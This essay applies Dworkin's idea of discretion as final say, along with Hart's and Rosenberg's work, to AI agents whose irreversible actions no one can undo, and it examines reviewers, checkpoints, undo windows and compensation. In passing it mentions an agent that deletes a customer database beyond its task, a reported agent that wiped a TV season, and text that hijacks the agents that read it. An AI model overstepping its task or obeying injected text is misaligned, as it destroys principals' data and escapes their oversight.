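# Final, unreviewable decisions by AI agents: discretion in Dworkin's second sense

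## What does it mean to have discretion because no one can overrule you?

Discretion is the latitude a person has in making a decision under someone else's authority. In *The Model of Rules* (1967), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished three senses of the word: the decision takes judgment, no one else may review and reverse it, or the authority has set no standard for it. The second sense concerns only who makes the final decision. Dworkin's examples were human officials, but this sense also describes AI systems that act without waiting for a person's approval.

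Suppose a company tells an AI agent to delete every file in a shared folder that no one has opened for three years. Each file carries a date of last use, so the agent only has to read the dates. Overnight, it permanently erases 4,000 files. No employee sees the list first, and the company keeps no backup. The agent has no discretion in one sense, because the instruction settled which files to delete, but it has a great deal in another, because no one can overrule its decision even if it misread a date.

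An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments, and not only by producing text. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, notes that there is no agreed definition, but that agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, which in the example is the company. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, similarly defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act.

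The standards are the instructions and rules that determine what the agent ought to decide. Review means that someone with the power to stop, change or undo a decision examines it. An engineer who reads the agent's log the next day and spots a bad deletion has reviewed it only if there is still a way to get the file back. A checkpoint is a point at which the agent must wait for a human decision before it acts.

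The standards that apply to an agent's decision and the user's ability to reverse it can vary separately. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents check with the user when they should, opens with a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. Under that same instruction, the agent could move a thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently, which the user cannot undo.

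### Dworkin's three senses

For Dworkin, the word "discretion" only makes sense when applied to someone whose job is to make decisions under standards set by a particular authority, such as a sergeant under orders or a contest judge under the rules of the contest. He compares discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because there is a ring around it. Removing the standards would therefore eliminate discretion rather than increase it. A sergeant deciding what to eat on his day off is free to choose, but he has no discretion in this sense because he isn't deciding under an authority's standards.

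A claim that somebody has discretion is incomplete until it specifies under which standards and relative to which authority. If a system administrator at the company had kept a copy of the disk, the agent's decision to delete would have been final relative to the employee who typed the instruction, but the administrator could still have reversed it.

In the simplest of the three senses, discretion means judgment. Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. It may be hard to work out which men those are, because one has served longest, another has been on more patrols, and a third has seen worse fighting. Somebody who tells an outsider that the order left the sergeant a lot of discretion may mean only that he could not apply it mechanically.

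Dworkin uses baseball to illustrate discretion as final say. The second-base umpire decides whether the ball or the runner reached second base first, and the head umpire, though senior, has no power to substitute a different view. People speak of discretion in this sense, he observes, when describing hierarchies in which some officials outrank others but the lines of authority differ from one class of decision to the next. The second-base umpire has this discretion even though the standard for the call is definite, since either the ball got there first or it didn't.

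The sergeant has strong discretion if the lieutenant tells him to pick any five men he likes, because no standard in the order covers the choice. A dog-show judge has strong discretion to judge airedales before boxers if the rules don't set an order of events. Dworkin adds that strong discretion is not a licence to behave in any way at all. Others can still call the sergeant's choice stupid or malicious by ordinary standards of good sense and fairness, which apply to nearly everything people do and don't come from the lieutenant's order.

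Five years later, in *Social Rules and Legal Theory*, Dworkin (1972) restated the distinction in terms of duty, with some new examples. A person has discretion as judgment if reasonable people can interpret the standards that define his duty in different ways. He has discretion as final say if no higher authority may review his decision and set it aside, as when the rules of a game leave the offside call to the linesman. He has strong discretion if the standards that impose duties on him do not purport to impose any duty about this particular decision. A lease imposes many duties on a tenant, but if it includes an option to renew, the tenant may choose whether to use that option.

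Defining the senses in terms of duty makes it easier to see which ones can go together. Judges on a country's highest court of appeal often have to use judgment, and no higher court can set aside their decisions, so they have two kinds of discretion. Dworkin points out that they may still properly treat a case as a question of what their duty requires, so they lack the third kind. The agent in the shared folder had the rarer combination of the final say and hardly any need for judgment.

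### The men the sergeant "deemed" most experienced

Dworkin tests the distinction on an order that seems to blur it. The lieutenant orders the sergeant to select the five men he deems most experienced, then adds that the sergeant has discretion to choose them. What is the addition for?

The "deemed" clause cannot grant strong discretion, because that would contradict the order that precedes it. The lieutenant has set experience as the standard for the whole choice. If the sergeant thinks Jones is his most experienced man but leaves him behind because he dislikes him, the sergeant has disobeyed. The word "deemed" does not excuse him, because it only lets him judge who is most experienced.

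The lieutenant also cannot be using "discretion" to say that the choice takes judgment, or at least it would be pointless to say so, because the order already told the sergeant to go by what he deems, and to deem is to judge. Dworkin remarked earlier that people mention this kind of discretion when their audience does not yet know that the standards are hard to apply, but the sergeant knows this from the order he has just heard.

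The lieutenant must therefore mean that the sergeant has the final say and no one will review his list. The lieutenant may privately think that Brown has seen more action than one of the five, but he will not swap them. Dworkin gives a similar example from boxing, where the rules award a round to the more aggressive fighter and give the referee discretion to decide which fighter that is. The rule already supplies the standard, and everyone can see that applying it takes judgment, so "discretion" must also mean that no one will review the referee's decision.

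The argument works by elimination, and it assumes that the lieutenant meant the words to add something to the order. An officer might say "use your discretion" only as encouragement, and then the words would grant nothing. But if they do add something, it is hard to see what else it could be.

A clause of the National Security Act of 1947 came close to the lieutenant's order. It said the Director of the CIA may "in his discretion" dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem" this necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States. The Director dismissed a covert electronics technician who had told a security officer that he was gay. The technician sued, partly under the statute that lets courts review what federal agencies do. In *Webster, Director of Central Intelligence v. Doe* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that part of his suit, partly because Congress had written "shall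 deem" instead of simply allowing dismissals that are necessary or advisable. The justices could see no basis on which a court could assess the Director's decision, short of cross-examining him about his views on national security.

That is final say, but the Court's reasoning differed from Dworkin's. In his example, "deemed" means only that the sergeant must judge, and the added grant of discretion rules out review. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on the word "deem" itself. It also reasoned that the clause left judges without a meaningful standard to apply, which sounds a little like strong discretion, though Dworkin treats that as separate from final say. The clause did give the Director a standard, the interests of the United States, but the Court found no way for anyone else to hold him to it. A Director who dismissed someone over a private grudge would still have departed from that standard.

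The ruling also supports the point that discretion is always relative to some authority. Judges could not review the Director's decision under the ordinary review statute, but the Court held that they could still hear the technician's constitutional claims. The Court also understood the government to concede that he could challenge a failure by the CIA to follow its own regulations.

### Why this sense is "weak"

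Dworkin calls both discretion as judgment and discretion as final say weak because they leave the decision-maker bound by the authority's standards. Weak discretion can still have serious consequences. An umpire's call may decide a championship, and an agent that no one can overrule may wipe out a company's records. The sergeant who must pick the most experienced men is still bound by that standard when the lieutenant promises to leave his list alone. Only strong discretion frees the decision-maker from the authority's standards. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Session 4 Dworkin, selections from Taking Rights Seriously* label the three senses use of judgment, finality, and freedom from standards set by the authority.

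Dworkin's doughnut fits some of these senses of discretion better than others. With strong discretion, the hole is the area the standards do not cover. But when an agent has final say, the standards may cover everything, and the gap is in supervision. In the shared folder, for example, there was a rule for each file but nobody in a position to enforce it.

Baseball has since changed Dworkin's example in a way that isolates final say. *8.02 Appeal of Umpire Decisions*, as printed by Baseball Rules Academy, makes final any umpire's decision that involves judgment, including whether a runner is safe or out. It also forbids an umpire to seek to reverse another's decision unless the one who made it asks. A manager who thinks a decision conflicts with the rules may appeal, but only to the umpire who made it. Because the rule makes calls final when they require judgment, it may be one reason people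 confuse the two senses of discretion.

According to MLB's *Replay Review*, the major leagues introduced video replay for disputed home runs in 2008 and extended it in 2014 to most other calls, including tag and force plays. One exception, whether a fielder touched second base while turning a double play, lasted until 2016. Umpires at a command centre in New York now watch the footage and can change the call. Their decision is final, and no one may review it.

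Under replay review, the umpire at second base still has to judge whether the runner beat the ball, and a close play takes as much judgment as it did in 1967. But an official in New York now has the final say. The umpire keeps a little of that authority, because the replay official lets his call stand unless there is clear and convincing evidence against it. Still, the example is close to a clean case of adding review without changing the standard.

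### The same change in reverse

With AI agents, the reverse often happens, and the principal keeps the instructions but removes the reviewer. This is hard to describe in the usual vocabulary. IMDA bases an agent's autonomy mainly on its instructions and the level of human involvement, and puts both on a single scale. An agent that follows a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one that uses its own judgment, and an agent that needs approval for every action has less than one that a human merely observes. In one illustration, a software agent near the low end may modify files only with human approval at each step "and/or" according to a fixed procedure.

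Dworkin's distinction is a reason to be wary of that "and/or". The agent in the shared folder followed a fixed procedure exactly, which would put it near the low end, but no one could have stopped it. A second agent's principal might tell it to tidy the folder as it thinks best, but require it to show an employee each file before deleting it. This agent uses a lot of judgment but never has the final say. Calling one agent more autonomous than the other hides how they differ.

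IMDA's advice on where humans should step in matches Dworkin's distinction. It recommends checkpoints before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, and makes no exception for agents with clear instructions.

Researchers who have borrowed from legal theory have tended to focus on discretion as judgment, rather than discretion as the power to make decisions no one can overrule. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares judges with the people and models that decide which of an AI system's answers is better, and takes from Dworkin the idea that decision-makers must balance principles according to their weight. The need for judgment is a real problem, but a principal could solve it completely with instructions so exact that they left nothing to weigh, and still have an agent that no one can overrule.

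In the shared folder example, suppose that until last week an employee had to approve the agent's list before it could delete anything. The company found this slow and removed the approval step, but left the instruction, the folder and the model unchanged. In Dworkin's terms, the agent gained discretion only in the sense of having the final say. The instruction was already strict, so stricter wording would not take that discretion away. The company would have to put a reviewer back, or at least keep a copy of the files. The same standards still apply to the agent's decision, so people can judge it wrong even if no one can reverse it.

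## Can a final decision still be wrong?

It makes sense to call a decision a mistake even when no one can overturn it. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used an imaginary game to show this in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). At first the players keep score themselves. Each applies the scoring rule as honestly as he can, and they usually agree. They then appoint an official scorer to settle their few disputes and make his rulings final.

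Once a game has an official scorer, the score is, in a sense, whatever he says it is, and a player's own tally has no effect on the result. But the players have kept the original scoring rule and only added a second rule about whose application of it counts. The scorer still has a duty to apply the original rule, and he can fail in it because he makes an honest mistake, is drunk, or cheats. In Hart's terms, his rulings are final but not infallible. If he records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though recording it was an error.

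Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer chooses. People might enjoy the game if the scorer were fairly consistent. But his rulings could not be right or wrong, because there would be no other rule to judge them by.

In the ordinary game, a player who keeps his own tally is applying the same rule as the scorer, but unofficially, whereas in scorer's discretion he could only guess what the scorer will announce. The AI agent that deleted 4,000 files from the shared folder was in the ordinary scorer's position. An employee who checked the dates afterwards and said that one file should have stayed would be applying the company's instruction, not making a failed prediction about the agent.

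Hart was mainly arguing against the theory that the law is simply what the courts say it is. The theory has some merit. If a country's highest court misreads a statute, pointing out the mistake changes nobody's legal rights. The legislature can pass a new statute, but it has to do so only because the ruling stands. Hart replies that judges take office under existing standards and do not regard themselves as free to ignore them.

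He also points out that every system of appeals has to end with someone who can make mistakes. Under MLB's replay system, that person is the video official in New York. If finality made a call correct, the umpire at second base would have been infallible until 2014, when the video official would have become infallible instead.

Dworkin discusses the same theory more briefly in *The Model of Rules*. Some people, whom he calls nominalists, hold that judges always have discretion, even when a clear rule applies, because judges are the final arbiters of the law. He answers that this is discretion only in the sense of having the final say, which has no bearing on whether rules or principles bind the court.

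Both replies need a standard definite enough for a decision to violate. Hart says people can tell an ordinary game from a game of scorer's discretion only because the scoring rule has a core of settled meaning, even if it is vague at the edges. Suppose a company told an agent to delete "whatever isn't useful" and kept no copies. Deleting this month's payroll would clearly be wrong, but for many files there might be no fact about whether the agent had made a mistake. Dworkin was more optimistic than Hart, because he thought principles still bind a judge when the rules don't settle a case.

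### A right to be wrong

Trial judges often hold a milder form of this power. In *Appellate Review of Trial Court Discretion*, a talk to American appeals judges, Rosenberg (1975) separated two things that lawyers call discretion, a judge's freedom from rules when making a decision and a limit on what a higher court may do about that decision afterwards. The second gives the trial judge what Rosenberg called "a limited right to be wrong". Appeals judges may let a ruling stand even when they think it was mistaken and the mistake mattered. Christie (1986), in *An Essay on Discretion*, remarks that this looks very much like Dworkin's second sense.

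One of Rosenberg's cases concerned a railway worker named Barrett, who said an accident had left him with a permanent, uncontrollable twitch of the head. A jury awarded him $12,500. The railway's investigators then filmed him going at least two hours without a twitch. When he learned they were following him, the twitching started again, and it lasted until the railway's deadline for requesting a new trial had passed. Later film showed him apparently recovered. The trial judge admitted there were "some strange things" in the case but refused to set the award aside for fraud.

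The appeals court upheld the judge's finding of no fraud, and said it would also have upheld a finding of fraud. Barrett either deceived the court or didn't, so one of those findings would have been wrong, and the appeals court would have let either stand.

The right to be wrong comes in grades. Under the highest, Grade A, a ruling is virtually immune from reversal. Rosenberg's example is the case of Skidmore, another injured railwayman, whose employer wanted the jury to answer specific questions instead of just saying who had won. The trial judge refused. All three appeals judges thought he should have agreed, but they upheld him because he could refuse "for any reason or no reason whatever". An example of the lowest grade is a New York case about a firm that diluted Scotch whisky on a boat in the harbour. The state's highest court acknowledged the lower court's discretion but reversed its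 decision for relying on an "untenable" ground, which Rosenberg thought greatly weakened that discretion.

Skidmore's case is arguably not an example of a right to be wrong. The appeals court said it could not hold that the judge had erred, since the rule left the choice entirely to him. He had strong discretion as well as the final say, so his choice broke no standard, even if it was unwise. Barrett's case is a better example because the question of fraud had a correct answer.

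Rosenberg also asked why appeals courts should defer in this way. He rejected the arguments that they are too busy to check everything and that constant reversals demoralise trial judges, because both would justify leaving any ruling alone. He accepted two other reasons. Sometimes the circumstances vary too much for anyone to write a general rule, and sometimes the trial judge was there, as in Barrett's case, and saw things that a written record conveys badly.

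That second reason only makes sense if the ruling can be right or wrong, since otherwise a good view of the witness would be no advantage. The reason also depends on technology. Rosenberg predicted that if video ever gave appeals judges nearly as good a view as the trial judge's, they might have to rethink their deference. Baseball reached that point in 2014, when MLB announced a replay system that gave officials in New York live video from most of the cameras in each ballpark, while the umpires on the field had no monitor.

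These examples fill all four combinations of tight or loose standards with reviewable or final decisions:

| | Someone else can reverse the decision | No one else can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tight standard | A second-base umpire today, deciding whether the ball beat the runner | A second-base umpire in 1967, making the same call |
| Loose standard | A trial judge deciding whether an incident in court has unfairly swayed the jury | The trial judge in Skidmore's case, choosing what kind of verdict to request |

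The case in the lower left also comes from Rosenberg. A man named Fitzgerald was suing his employer over the loss of an eye. During closing arguments, a blind man with a white cane walked up to Fitzgerald's lawyer, whispered something and left. The lawyer then told the jury that if Fitzgerald lost his other eye, he would be totally blind. The trial judge refused to declare a mistrial. That decision takes a lot of judgment, but an appeals court reversed it.

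### Disobeying when no one can overrule you

Dworkin allows that someone with strong discretion can be criticized, but not for disobedience. If the lieutenant says to pick any five men and the sergeant picks five who have been awake all night, the choice is foolish, but it does not break the order. Likewise, Dworkin says that a contest official with strong discretion can make a mistake, but cannot deprive a competitor of a decision the competitor was entitled to. If the rules let a dog-show judge choose which breed to see first, no owner can complain that the judge owed her dog the first turn.

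Someone who has only the final say can commit both of these wrongs. *A Sporting Dilemma and Its Jurisprudence* (Lenta and Beck, 2006) discusses a cricket puzzle, devised by the philosopher Colin Radford, in which the umpire would commit both even while reaching a fair result. A batsman is out if a fielder catches the ball off his bat before it lands. He is also out "leg before wicket" if his leg blocks a ball that would have hit the stumps behind him, unless the ball touched his bat first. The umpire sees a ball strike the batsman's leg in front of the stumps and fly into a fielder's hands, and is unsure only whether it grazed the bat first.

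Suppose a cricket umpire is sure that a batsman is out, but can't tell whether the ball touched the bat before it hit his pad and was caught. If it did, the batsman is out caught. If it didn't, he is out leg before wicket. But the laws of cricket require the umpire to specify which, and to give the batsman the benefit of any doubt, so the umpire must rule him not out. Suppose the umpire rules him out anyway and no one can change the decision. The fielding side gets the wicket it earned, but the umpire has still broken the laws he is supposed to uphold, and the batsman has lost a decision that those laws entitled him to.

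The contrast carries over to AI agents. Imagine two agents whose deletions no one can undo. The first is told to free up space by deleting any 500 files it chooses. If it deletes the ones the staff use every day, it has chosen stupidly, but it has not disobeyed. The second may delete only files no one has opened for three years. If it deletes a report someone opened last week, it has disobeyed, and the person who relied on the instruction has lost a file she was entitled to keep.

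Christie argues that different criticisms fit the two kinds of authority, though he concedes that the two sometimes merge at the edges. People can call any decision stupid or impractical, but they can also call it wrong only where a standard applies. He is answering an imagined cynic who finds the distinction empty. The cynic thinks that if others will enforce a decision even when they believe it is wrong, the decision-maker might as well have the authority to decide however he likes.

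### Whether standards keep their hold

The cynic might accept that reply but ask how long the extra criticism will matter. A decision-maker who departs from a standard without being reversed may do so again, and in time everyone may come to expect it. The standard would then have no effect in practice, and the final say would have become strong discretion.

The label "weak" may also be wrong for final say. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, suggests that Dworkin's "weak" and "strong" make most sense as measures of power. A lieutenant who orders a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol keeps most of the power over who goes, while one who says "any five" gives it all away. Shiner does not discuss final say, but the same measure could apply to it. A lieutenant who cannot change the sergeant's list has given up a good deal of power, even if the order is as strict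 as before.

Hart accepts part of the objection. A game survives a few bad rulings, but if they become frequent, or the scorer openly rejects the scoring rule, the players must either stop accepting his rulings or find that they are now playing "scorer's discretion". But Hart denies that the possibility of this change shows it has already happened. For him, a rule that binds judges exists as long as they generally comply with it and most people treat departures as wrong, even if no one can undo the results. Whether a standard still binds therefore depends partly on how people behave.

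Baseball offers a partial test. To force a runner out at second base, a fielder holding the ball must touch the base before the runner gets there. In a double play, he then throws to first base for a second out, often with the runner sliding at his legs. For years umpires gave the first out even if the fielder had only been near the base, a practice called the "neighborhood play". According to MLB's *Neighborhood Play*, the rulebook did not explicitly mention this leeway, and umpires allowed it for safety, so the fielder could get out of the runner's way. According to WordDisk's *Neighborhood play*, such a play is not an out under any code of rules.

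MLB exempted the neighborhood play from video review until 2016. WGBH (2014) quoted the Associated Press as saying the league feared that hard-charging runners would knock down fielders who had to stay on the base. After a season in which sliding runners injured several infielders, MLB made the play reviewable and wrote a new rule restricting slides. Its announcement included no change to the rule on outs, but fielders now had to touch the base because someone could check whether they had.

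This supports the objection. Umpires had been calling outs on double plays that the rule did not allow, and the league accepted it. By Hart's own test, the requirement to touch the base had arguably lapsed on double plays, since fielders did not have to comply and umpires did not penalise them.

The umpires' final say made the leeway at second base easier to keep, but it lasted because people in the game wanted it. Before 2014, umpires had the final say on every force play there, yet the leeway that MLB describes covered only double plays, where strict enforcement could get someone hurt. The league also knew about the practice and chose to protect it when video review arrived.

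The strike zone is a messier case. It is the area over home plate that a pitch must cross to count as a strike if the batter doesn't swing. MLB's *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026) explains that since this season players can appeal the plate umpire's ball and strike calls to an automated tracking system. MLB (2026) reported that the zone human umpires had been calling ran from 24.2% to 55.6% of the batter's height, while the new system's zone runs from 27% to 53.5%. For a batter six feet tall, the umpires' zone reached about two inches lower and an inch and a half higher. Blum (2026) reported in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* that the system overturned 54% of challenged calls in its first season. Players don't challenge calls at random, so that is not the umpires' overall error rate.

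The league introduced a new definition of the zone along with the appeals, so some of this gap may reflect the change in definition rather than decades of unreviewed drift. Fox News reported that umpires have become less willing to call strikes, and attributed this to both the new zone and the embarrassment of having a call overturned, though these two explanations are hard to separate.

UmpScorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026), which explains how the site measures umpires' accuracy, treats the new zone as a formal redefinition of a strike. It argues that if the system can overturn umpires, its zone is the "operative definition". This is the cynic's view that the standard that counts is the one the reviewer enforces. It is a sensible way to grade umpires when the reviewer uses a new standard, but it doesn't fit second base, where the officials in New York were enforcing the old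 one.

### Blame, liability and later correction

People can judge a decision by a standard even when no one can reverse it. Christie retells two college football stories from an earlier article by Rosenberg. In 1940 a confused official gave Cornell a fifth attempt to score, when the rules allow four, and Cornell used it to beat Dartmouth. In 1961 officials wrongly gave Notre Dame another kick after time had run out, and Notre Dame beat Syracuse 17–15. Christie writes that everyone agreed the officials were wrong but that no redress was possible.

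Dartmouth did get redress, but from Cornell rather than from an official. After Cornell's coaches watched the film of the game, the university conceded, and the result became a 3–0 win for Dartmouth. No one had the power to make Cornell concede, and it did so because the rule about four attempts still mattered to it.

A court deciding liability can also apply a standard to an act that no one can undo. If an agent permanently deletes a client's records, a court may order the company to pay for them. To do so, it may have to decide whether the agent's instructions allowed the deletion, as a reviewer would have. But this remedy is not always available. In the United States, a litigant generally cannot sue a judge for damages over a mistaken ruling.

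A later correction affects future decisions but does not undo the original one. The league's 2016 change applied to double plays in the next season, but it did not take back any outs from earlier ones. A company can likewise correct how an agent reads dates before the agent cleans another folder.

Standards can even become firmer while higher authorities keep upholding whatever the decision-maker does. Under American federal rules, a party who misses the deadline for requesting a jury can still ask the trial judge for one, who has discretion to grant or refuse it. Rosenberg cites an analysis which found that appeals courts regularly upheld these rulings, whichever way the judge had ruled. But as the appeals judges read the rulings and explained why they upheld them, they gradually worked out principles that the rule did not contain. Under these principles, a judge should grant a late request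 if it does not harm the other side and the party has a good excuse for the delay.

These points show that having the final say is different from having strong discretion. They do less to address the practical worry, because blame, liability and later correction all depend on someone finding out what happened. Umpires make their calls in front of a crowd and trial judges leave a record, but an AI agent that erases a file may also erase the evidence that it should have kept the file. If the company has saved a log of the dates, an employee can still show that the agent misread one. Without a log, the deletion still breaches the instruction, but the company may never learn of it, and the agent may repeat the mistake in the next folder.

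It also matters whether people tolerate a departure from an instruction or don't notice it. Suppose the agent has been rounding two years and ten months up to three and deleting files of that age. If the company knows and lets it continue, the instruction has changed in practice, much as the rule about touching second base did. If the company doesn't know, it hasn't accepted the change, so the instruction still means three years and the agent has been breaking it every time it deletes one of those files.

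## What makes an AI agent's decision final?

A decision can be final for two reasons. It has conferred finality if a rule or grant denies everyone else the power to reverse it, as with the second-base umpire's calls in 1967. It has factual finality if no one is able to undo it, whatever the rules say. The AI agent's deletion of 4,000 files from the shared folder was final in this second way, because the company was free to overrule the agent but had no copy of the files.

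A decision that no one has the authority to reverse may still be possible to undo, and a decision that is open to review may be impossible to undo. A court order could easily have reinstated the dismissed CIA technician, but judges had no power to issue one under the ordinary review statute. A surgeon who removes the wrong kidney answers to a chief of surgery, who can discipline him but cannot restore the kidney. A company could make its AI agent's payments to a supplier final in both ways by promising never to contest them and using a payment system that cannot return money.

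The two kinds of finality, by rule and in fact, also end differently. Whoever made a decision final by rule can change the rule, as MLB did when it introduced replay. Changing a rule can't bring back a deleted file, but a decision that looks factually final may turn out not to be if someone finds a copy. With AI agents the finality is usually factual, because a company has little reason to forbid itself to overrule its own software.

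### Can an agent have discretion that nobody gave it?

Dworkin's second sense of discretion concerns authority, so an agent that merely does something irreversible arguably has no discretion in that sense. A burglar who burns a stolen painting does something irreversible, but we wouldn't say he had discretion over the painting, because no authority gave him the job of deciding what to do with it.

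The objection is right about some agents. Suppose a company asks an agent to correct a spelling mistake on its website, and the agent also deletes the customer database. Nobody authorized the agent to decide what should happen to the database. Saying it had discretion would suggest that the company had trusted it with that decision, when the company had only failed to restrict its access.

The case of the agent in the shared folder is harder to dismiss. The company gave the agent the job of deciding which files met the three-year standard, so it had some authority, but the company had not agreed to treat its decisions as final. Unlike the lieutenant, who promised to leave the sergeant's list alone, the company made no promise, but its arrangements left it unable to interfere. If the company knew it had no copy of the files and chose not to look at the agent's list first, it gave up the final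 say about as completely as the lieutenant did. If it wrongly believed it had backups, it didn't give up the final say on purpose, and Dworkin's vocabulary fits less well.

Like the umpire's call, an agent's deletion falls under a standard and can violate it, and no one will later correct the error. But the umpire was given the authority to make a final decision, so other people had to act on it. When the umpire called a runner out, the runner had to leave the field and the scorer had to record the out, even if both had seen the ball arrive late. An agent's deletion gives nobody a reason to accept the decision, so the company can call it a mistake, apologise to the client and try to rewrite the missing contract from memory.

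Conferred finality also tends to have a reason, such as Rosenberg's point that the trial judge saw the witness. Factual finality may result only from how a storage system handles deletions, and perhaps no one ever judged that the agent was well placed to have the last word. Factual finality also has no defined scope. The umpire had the last word on plays at his own base, whereas an agent can make a final decision about anything it can access. When an agent oversteps its task, it is therefore more accurate to call its decision final than to say it had discretion.

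### What a reviewer needs

To review an agent's decision, someone has to know about it, have time to act, be competent to recognise and correct a mistake, and have the power to reverse the decision. If the agent has already acted, there must also be an earlier state to go back to. A checkpoint meets that last condition because the agent hasn't changed anything yet.

Suppose the company now keeps a copy of each deleted file for a week, and the agent wrongly deletes a contract. The decision is no longer final, but it would become final if any one condition for reversing it failed. If nobody notices within the week, the copy expires. If lawyers need the contract in court that afternoon and retrieval takes two days, the copy comes too late. An employee may read the list of deleted files in time but mistake the contract for an old draft. Another may recognise it but lack permission to restore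 files, while the administrator who has permission refuses. Or the copy may be corrupt.

Ignorance and incompetence make a decision final only if they last until the copy expires. Until then, a better-informed colleague might still review it.

Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software and databases, offers an undo window, a fixed period after an action in which the user can still fully reverse it. When a customer deletes a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds their data, Railway keeps it for 48 hours. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a post on Railway's support forum, meirelon complained that a volume was still there after repeated attempts to delete it. An automated reply explained that the deletion had worked, that the volume was being kept for the 48 hours, and that Railway had emailed a link for restoring it. Meirelon wanted the data gone, but someone who had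 deleted the wrong volume and overlooked the email could have lost everything on it without knowing it could be restored.

Another customer did know the window was open. According to *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), the customer tried to rescue the data by attaching the volume to a running service. Railway's tools listed the volume as ready and showed the date it would disappear, but every attempt to open its files failed.

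Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set a stricter test for whether an agent's action allows exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the party being assessed must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Suppose a log records that an agent changed a salary from $50,000 to $5,000. A clerk who can read the log but cannot edit the payroll cannot restore the earlier figure without help.

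A decision is reviewable if anyone at all can reverse it, so review doesn't strictly require that people be able to undo an action without help. That ability still matters, because people who need help may not get it soon enough, or at all.

### From deleted files to injured people

Irreversible actions differ in what someone could do about them afterwards.

| Action | How someone might reverse it | What may remain anyway |
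|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | Restore a copy, if there is one | Whatever went wrong while the file was missing |
| Making a payment | Have the bank void it | Fees, delays and what the recipient learned |
| Sending a message | Stop it before it goes out | What the reader now knows |
| Publishing a document | Take it down, which only stops new readers | Copies, and everyone who has read it |
| Injuring someone | No one can | The injury, or the fact that it happened |

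Deletions vary most in how far they can be reversed. A good copy can restore almost everything, but without one the loss may be total. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air.

Archiving an agent's emails doesn't make them reversible, because a company can't make a customer forget one. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any action meant to deliver content to outsiders in their least reversible class, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. Publication raises the same problem with more readers, though taking the material down can limit the damage. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a malicious text that hijacks each agent that reads it and spreads to others. The channel's administrators could remove the text to prevent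 further infections, but that would not restore the agents it had already reached. The paper also treats physical harm by a robot as irreversible, and suggests preventing it or compensating for it.

Payments are unusual because their finality depends heavily on rules. Money in a bank is an entry in the bank's records, which the bank could in principle change back, so finality depends on whether anyone has the right to make it do so. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that banks can void fraudulent transactions and that American law lets consumers dispute fraudulent card charges. It also predicts resistance to reversals, because merchants find it hard to plan around sales that may be undone. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classes payments on a blockchain, a shared ledger with no bank in charge, as irreversible. If an agent sends $500 to the wrong person, whether that decision is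 final may therefore depend on how it paid.

Finality also depends on when the action leaves the principal's control. *Cordon* (2026) proposes a system for managing what agents do. The system can roll back local changes, but it has to delay, audit or compensate for effects that others can see. An email waiting in an outbox is as reversible as a draft, but it becomes final when it is sent.

### Restoring and compensating

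When no one can restore the earlier state, someone may still be able to make up for the loss. Computer scientists call this compensation. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces its version to Garcia-Molina and Salem's 1987 work on "sagas", long jobs made of separate steps. If a later step fails, the system counterbalances each finished step with another action. For example, a travel agent that has booked a hotel and then can't find a flight cancels the booking.

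Researchers disagree about whether an action is still irreversible if someone can compensate for it. *Revisable by Design* calls an action irreversible only if no compensation exists or compensating would cost too much. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* calls it irreversible if the system running the agent cannot restore the earlier state by itself, which includes any sent email. *Task-State Governance* (2026) puts a mistaken notification in a separate category because the agent can send a cancellation afterward.

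The categories matter because a refund doesn't fully undo a payment. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) points out that a system can record a payment but cannot restore what came before it. Compensation produces a state that matches the earlier one only under a looser comparison. After a $500 payment and a $500 refund, the balance is what it was, but the statement shows two transactions and the recipient knows that the company tried to pay. The refund is as good as an undo if the company cares only about its balance, but it hardly helps if the payment revealed a secret takeover.

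An agent's decision is still final, in the sense that the agent had the last word, if someone has only compensated for the loss it caused. A court that makes a company pay for a client's lost files shifts the cost of the deletion but does not overrule the agent that deleted them. If compensation counted as reversal, very few decisions would be final, since money can make up for most losses to some extent. *Task-State Governance* makes a similar point about software design, and warns that an undo button can create an illusion of complete reversibility. In its design, the screen that offers to roll back an agent's work also marks the effects that the system cannot compensate for automatically.

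Restoring a file can erase work done after the agent's edit. Waghmare and Sufi ran 48 small trials of recovering a text file after an agent had edited it. In some, another person had changed the file in the meantime, and putting back the saved copy recovered the original exactly but erased that person's work. A more careful method, which merged the versions, kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs but did not proceed when they overlapped. In another test, they created a database table and then removed it, which left an empty internal table behind. Few people would mind that leftover, but a colleague would mind losing a morning's work, even if the original file was restored exactly. Because the files were artificial, the trials show that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

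A rollback can easily restore an agent's memory without undoing what the agent did, such as sending an email. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that restore the agent's own memory, and even fewer undo effects on the outside world.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

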